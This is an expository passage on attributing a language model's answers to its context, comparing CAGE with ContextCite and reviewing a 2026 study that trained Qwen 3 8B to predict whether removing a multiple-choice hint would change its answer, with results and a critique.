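The rescaling also makes CAGE attribute all the influence on a response to the prompt, because the scores for each generated sentence add up to one. If a model took the notice period from memory, CAGE would still divide the full score among the sentences of the prompt. ContextCite could instead give every sentence a score near zero, so the user would know that the answer may not come from the contract.

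### Models that predict their own ablation results

A language model can also learn to describe the effect of removing part of its input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3 8B multiple-choice questions ending with a hint such as "Hint: A". The hint named a random option, so it was often wrong. They ran the model with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, from the question and hint, whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and what the new answer would be.

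| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct | Correct answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the answer changed in about half of the examples. Asking a model whether a hint influenced it is therefore a poor substitute for removing the hint.

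Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But much of that lead may simply be because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. It will usually give the same answer as the original, whereas Llama has different knowledge and makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this task resembles earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs. They compared the trained model with other language models rather than with attention weights.

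The task is also much simpler than attributing an answer to a long document, because there is only one candidate for removal, always in the same position. A single run without the hint gives the true result, so predicting it saves little computation. Prediction could save far more if a model learned to identify the important passages among hundreds. Li and colleagues still recommend checking such predictions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.
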